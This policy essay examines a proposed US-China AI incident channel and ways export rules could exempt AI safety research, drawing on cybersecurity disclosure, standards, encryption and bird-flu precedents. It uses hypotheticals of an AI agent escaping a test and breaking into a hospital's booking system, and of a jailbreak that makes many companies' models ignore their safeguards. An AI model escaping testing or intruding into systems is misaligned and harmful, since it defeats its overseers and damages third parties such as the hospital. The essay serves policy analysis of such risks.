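Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the booking system of a hospital in Wuhan. Washington could tell Beijing that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company has shut the agent down. This message might stop Chinese officials from treating the break-in as an American attack, and it would reveal almost nothing about the technology. But to help the hospital repair its system, Washington would have to explain how the agent got in, and Chinese officials could then use the same technique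 against someone else. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and the problem would probably arise over technical details like these.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, describes a fuller version of the channel with four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, notifying each other of incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. The September texts cover only some of the information sharing and notification. Without agreed definitions, each government will decide for itself when it must warn the other. Neither will learn much from the other's accidents without reviews, and those lessons are the main thing an incident channel could contribute to safety research.

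### How much further the two governments might go

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows because the race is so close. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. His reasoning is persuasive for methods that might make a model more capable. It applies less to incident reports, because learning that a rival's agent broke into a hospital doesn't help either country catch up.

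McGuire spoke before Bessent's speech. An exchange on testing would go somewhat beyond what the leaders agreed in September, and there is no public sign yet that it has taken place. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected less in the short term, calling a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no major breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. The Geneva talks are a reason for doubt, because they were also a conversation about risks and led to nothing further. The incident channel makes the 2026 agreement more promising, since officials would have a reason to keep using it between summits.

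### What other governments share

The United States shares more with its allies than with China. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government AI institutes in November 2024, and members have since tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. That is much closer to joint research than anything Bessent has described. The founding members included Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China, which does not appear to have joined since. Membership would also be awkward because China's counterpart to these institutes doesn't seem to be set up for testing.

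China has taken part in the International AI Safety Report, and a Chinese scientist sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report is a limited channel for sharing research because it mostly summarises work that is already public. Chinese and American officials can learn from the 2026 edition that safeguards often fail, but not how to bypass them. Having the same summary could save the two delegations from arguing about basic facts.

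## How an exemption could be written

The 2026 talks did not change export law. A legislator who wanted to change it could not simply exempt "safety research", because officials have no reliable way to recognise it.

Officials have faced similar problems in computer security, technical standards and encryption. Each time they exempted something narrower that an exporter could recognise, such as reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it.

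### Proposals for testing models' knowledge of weapons

The most detailed proposal comes from Bloomfield and colleagues, who want the Commerce and State Departments to act in two steps. First, the agencies would issue guidance, which needs no change in the rules. They would confirm that good-faith biosecurity tests serve national security, explain which licences suit them, and promise to answer requests within a fixed time. Commerce would also confirm that the ban on helping weapons programmes does not apply to the testers. The deadline would probably help most, since getting a first licence can take longer than the tests.

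The second step is an exception in each set of regulations, so that approved organisations could test and repair models with foreign specialists without a licence for each one. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest these conditions:

- The specialists come from countries that the agencies have listed as low-risk.
- The organisation has biosecurity procedures and screens its staff.
- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
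- Auditors check from time to time that it is meeting the conditions.

Suppose a company in San Francisco employs a Canadian virologist and a Singaporean one. Under Commerce's rules, the company can already show the Canadian most of the biology in a test, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group. The company needs a licence for the Singaporean, and the exception would remove that requirement only if Commerce listed Singapore as low-risk. Under the State Department's rules, the company needs permission for both virologists whenever a test involves military biological agents, so the exception would make the most difference there.

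Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the same treatment to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which companies usually run at the same time. They don't say who would approve organisations or how an official would tell a good-faith test from a pretence.

OpenAI's request covers more and has fewer conditions. The "AI safety work" in Lehane's letter is broader than testing, and his "other sensitive domains" could include almost anything. He names no countries and offers no records or audits. His only limit is that the staff be "vetted", and he doesn't say by whom. In the same letter, he also asks for immunity from prosecution for companies that test whether their models produce child abuse material, and for those tests he accepts strict containment and test procedures cleared by the Justice Department or a similarly reputable body. The government could reasonably ask for a similar check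 on weapons tests.

Both proposals would mainly help companies that employ or hire foreign experts. A Chinese national at OpenAI might benefit from Lehane's proposal if she passed the vetting, but neither proposal would let an American company send its results to a laboratory in Beijing.

Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, makes a broader proposal, asking the Commerce Department for "clear carveouts" for non-commercial research, academic projects and open-source development, with safeguards. These would not depend on whether the research is about safety, so they would cover a university's work on making models more capable but not a company safety team's unpublished work. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 asked governments to "carve out" AI safety but offered no legal wording. There seems to be no draft law or regulation that would exempt safety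 research as a whole.

### Reporting a flaw to someone who can fix it

The closest precedent concerns hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, not including China, that agree on lists of sensitive goods and then write the controls into their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools for creating and running "intrusion software" because they were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. Intrusion software is, roughly, software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change what the computer does.

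The new controls also covered know-how for developing intrusion software. This was a problem for honest researchers, because a researcher who tells a manufacturer exactly how she broke into its router shares much the same information that a spyware company would sell. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, the industry objected strongly, according to Akin's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, and American negotiators went back to the other members.

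In 2017 the members agreed to exclude know-how shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS added this exclusion to American law in a rule of October 2021. The legal definition, quoted by HSF Kramer (2021), covers reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. The researcher can therefore explain her break-in to a Chinese router maker. The exclusion doesn't apply if she sells the same explanation to a broker who supplies spies.

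The 2021 rule also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, for tools that remain on the control list. The exception generally doesn't cover users in a group of countries that includes China, even private ones. According to the text on PocketLaw, however, it does cover private users there for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and deemed exports. Restrictions on government users in those countries mostly remain, even for disclosure, according to the version on eCFR. An American could therefore use the exception to send a Chinese company some things that she could not send to a Chinese ministry.

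This is a promising model for AI because the exporter has to show that she sent her work to someone whose job was to make a repair, which an investigator can check, rather than that the work belongs to a particular field. The present exclusion may not cover AI weaknesses, because a jailbreak is often just a cleverly worded message and so probably isn't intrusion software. If a government restricted jailbreaks, it would need to write a similar exclusion for them.

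Businesses will test the limits of such wording. BIS (2022) answers a question about penetration-testing software, which security teams use for practice attacks. The question is whether a company can use the exclusion for disclosure to send this software to any non-government customer in countries such as China, if the aim is to help the customer "increase its cybersecurity expertise". That aim is respectable, but the company isn't reporting or repairing a particular flaw. An AI exemption with equally loose wording would let a company sell a whole kit for attacking models as advice.

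The fix was also slow. Wassenaar members took four years to agree on the exclusion, and the American rule took effect only on 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, 2022). An AI rule that took eight years to correct would be useless for most of the models it was meant for.

### Standards meetings and published code

In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. American engineers were unsure what they could say at technical standards meetings that Huawei also attended. Some held back, which gave Huawei more influence over the standards. In June 2020 Commerce let Americans release some less sensitive technology to Huawei without a licence if they did so to help develop a standard. In 2022 it extended the permission to every organisation on the list, for work meant to lead to a published standard.

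An American and a Chinese company could use a rule like this to agree on a form for reporting AI accidents, or on how many times a tester should repeat a dangerous question. It would not cover the dangerous answers, because Commerce's rule permitted only less sensitive technology. Commerce's reason for the rule is also relevant to AI. It acted because its own restriction was reducing American companies' influence, not because it wanted to help Huawei.

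Encryption is the best precedent for a rule based on publication. The United States once treated encryption software as a munition. In 1994 the State Department allowed exports of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the code printed in it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government restriction that blocks speech before it is published.

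The court agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling lost its force. But in January 2000 the Commerce Department let anyone post encryption source code for the public to download, provided they emailed the government to say where it was. Since 2021 most such code has not required the email. Officials no longer had to guess whether a bank or a drug dealer would use a program. They only had to check whether it was available to everyone.

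American law already exempts most published AI research from these restrictions, so a new exemption for safety papers would mainly protect them against future ones. The Constitution may also give them some protection. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) look for legal ways to constrain dangerous AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles, but they conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". They think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could more easily require a licence to send a model's weights abroad than to publish a paper about the model.

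### The bird-flu paper that needed a licence

The Dutch government took the opposite approach in 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. He wanted to learn which mutations public health officials should watch for. An American advisory board first asked him to leave out the details, then supported publishing a revised version.

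Dutch officials told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send the manuscript to the American journal *Science*. European export rules exempted basic research and public information, but the officials did not think either exemption applied. He applied under protest, received the licence in April and published in June. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, interpreting the basic research exemption narrowly. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

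Fouchier's work was done for safety, but its content was close to a recipe, and the same is true of some AI evaluations. The case also shows a gap in any exemption for public information, because an author has to send a paper to editors and reviewers before it is public. The American rules avoid this by also covering drafts that an author submits to a journal for publication. An AI exemption based on those rules would need to cover such drafts too.

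The Dutch requirement delayed the paper very little, and the government never refused permission. The main harm was that the next virologist could not know whether the same officials would be as quick or as lenient.

### Four ways to draw the line

A rule can exempt research because of why someone did it, what it is about, who receives it or how it reaches them. Three cases show how much the choice matters:

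- An interpretability paper explains how models keep track of names in a long document. The researchers wanted to find out when a model was hiding something, but an engineer could use the result to design a model that needs fewer chips.
- A transcript records a model giving a tester detailed advice on growing a dangerous virus.
- A jailbreak, a message written in an odd format, gets models from a dozen companies to ignore their safeguards.

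| The rule looks at | Interpretability paper | Virus transcript | Shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Exempt | Exempt if the test was in good faith | Exempt if the sender wants the flaw fixed |
| Topic | Exempt if officials have listed interpretability | Restricted | Depends on whether the list includes attacks |
| Recipient | Exempt for listed countries only | Exempt for vetted experts | Exempt for listed countries, or for anyone who can fix it |
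| Channel | Exempt once published | Restricted in private, exempt if published | Restricted in private, exempt if published |

For the interpretability paper, the simplest test is the channel, meaning whether the work is published or shared privately. A rule based on the recipient would be hard to apply, since a company can't publish a paper for Canadians and keep Chinese readers from seeing it. A rule based on the topic would exempt the paper, but it would also exempt a private report on the same subject, which a Chinese laboratory could get without anyone else seeing it. A government could hold back the rare paper with a large effect on capabilities only by reviewing papers before publication, and it would face the same legal trouble that encryption licensing did.

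Researchers who need a model's weights have one less control to worry about. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Publication is a bad criterion for exempting the virus transcript. A company would need a licence to show the transcript to one Singaporean specialist who could help repair the model, while posting it online could take it outside Commerce's rules. Other laws might still punish the company, but an exemption should not reward the more dangerous choice. Purpose is also a poor criterion by itself, because a transcript from an honest test is just as useful to a terrorist who steals it. The recipient matters most here, and the conditions proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues are mostly about recipients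 and how the organisation protects the material.

The shared jailbreak needs a different kind of rule about who may be told. If an exemption covered only allied countries, a researcher could warn Google and Mistral but not Alibaba. The wording from computer security, which covers whoever is responsible for the repair, would let her warn all three. But Alibaba's engineers would then have an attack that also worked on American models. She could reduce that danger by first warning the companies whose models could do the most harm if jailbroken, and telling Alibaba once those companies had defences in place.

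China's draft controls combine these lines. They set thresholds for models, which is a test of topic, and exclude public technology, which is a test of channel. The "automatic" licences that the commerce ministry promises for open-source AI would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will get extra help with exports for sharing technology and writing rules together, which adds a test of recipient.

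None of these categories is for safety research, but some could cover it. If Moonshot AI wanted to send unreleased weights to Berkeley for a joint study of deception, it might get a licence almost immediately. But the automatic licences apply only to restricted technology, and the draft bans some tools for detecting fakes outright. Akin points out that the ministry has not yet released all the details.

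### How people could get round each rule

A rule based on purpose is the easiest to abuse, because only the exporter knows her purpose. A company sending practice networks to a partner abroad could truthfully describe them as a hacking evaluation, even if the partner wanted them for training. Records and audits would help catch this in San Francisco, but American auditors have little hope of inspecting the partner's training runs in Beijing.

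An exemption based on purpose works better when the customer's ordinary business gives evidence of that purpose. The same November rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A data centre can see whether its customer runs a shop, but it would have much more trouble seeing whether a customer that says it is studying alignment is really improving a product.

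An exemption defined by topic would encourage researchers to relabel their work. If interpretability were exempt and model design were not, researchers would present the paper on tracking names as interpretability even if they hoped to sell the result. A list of topics would also go out of date. Someone writing one in 2017 would have had little reason to treat learning from human feedback as commercially important. Numerical thresholds are harder to argue with but easy to plan around. ChinaTalk expects that Chinese companies could design models just under the draft's limit of two trillion parameters, or rush to release larger ones before the rule becomes final.

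A rule based on recipients is harder to cheat, but it takes a lot of checking because companies have subsidiaries and people change jobs. For chips, BIS now expects data centres to find out whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns their customers. Safety researchers would have to do something similar with co-authors and contractors, and what they share is easier to pass on than chips. Administrations also differ in which recipients they trust. The November rule removed a licence exception that the Biden administration had created for "certain allies and partners".

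Publication is hard to fake, because anyone can check whether a paper is public. But if the exemption also covers research that someone only intends to publish, a company could share unpublished work with foreign colleagues for years while promising that a paper was on its way. A deadline would help, for example one that ended the exemption if nothing had been published within 18 months. A researcher whose paper was rejected twice would then need a way to ask for more time.

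### Who would decide

Under most export rules, exporters first decide for themselves whether an export is controlled, and face penalties if they are wrong. In a flowchart BIS published for cybersecurity, exporters answer whether the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. If it is, that control does not cover the know-how. Self-judgement is quick and suits findings where a mistake would do little harm, but it works badly for weapons information. Just Security estimates that an expert needs hours to decide whether a single piece of technical information is controlled, and a safety team may produce thousands of model answers in a week.

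Approving organisations in advance would save much of that work. Officials would check a company's staff screening and storage once, and the company could then share a set of transcripts with people on its list. But the largest developers could meet the conditions far more easily than a university group or a two-person testing company, and some of the best testers work in small groups. The agencies could let a small group work under an approved company's supervision, but the group would then depend on the company whose model it was supposed to criticise.

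Letting ministers decide case by case is the least predictable method. When Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" by letter in June 2026, outsiders could not tell how a company became one. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, suggest that Commerce could instead publish a control on named capabilities, using its holding category for new technologies. Developers would then at least know which models worried the government, and a tester abroad could check beforehand whether she needed permission.

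The official who decides also needs technical help. Lehane wants CAISI to be the government's single "front door" for AI companies, and its staff can judge better than licensing officers whether a set of practice networks is meant for testing or for training. However, the head of BIS said that CAISI had done the evaluation behind the June order. A company that asks CAISI whether one of its own findings is exempt may worry that asking will lead to a restriction on its model, and would have good reason to want a written promise that the question can't be used to justify one.
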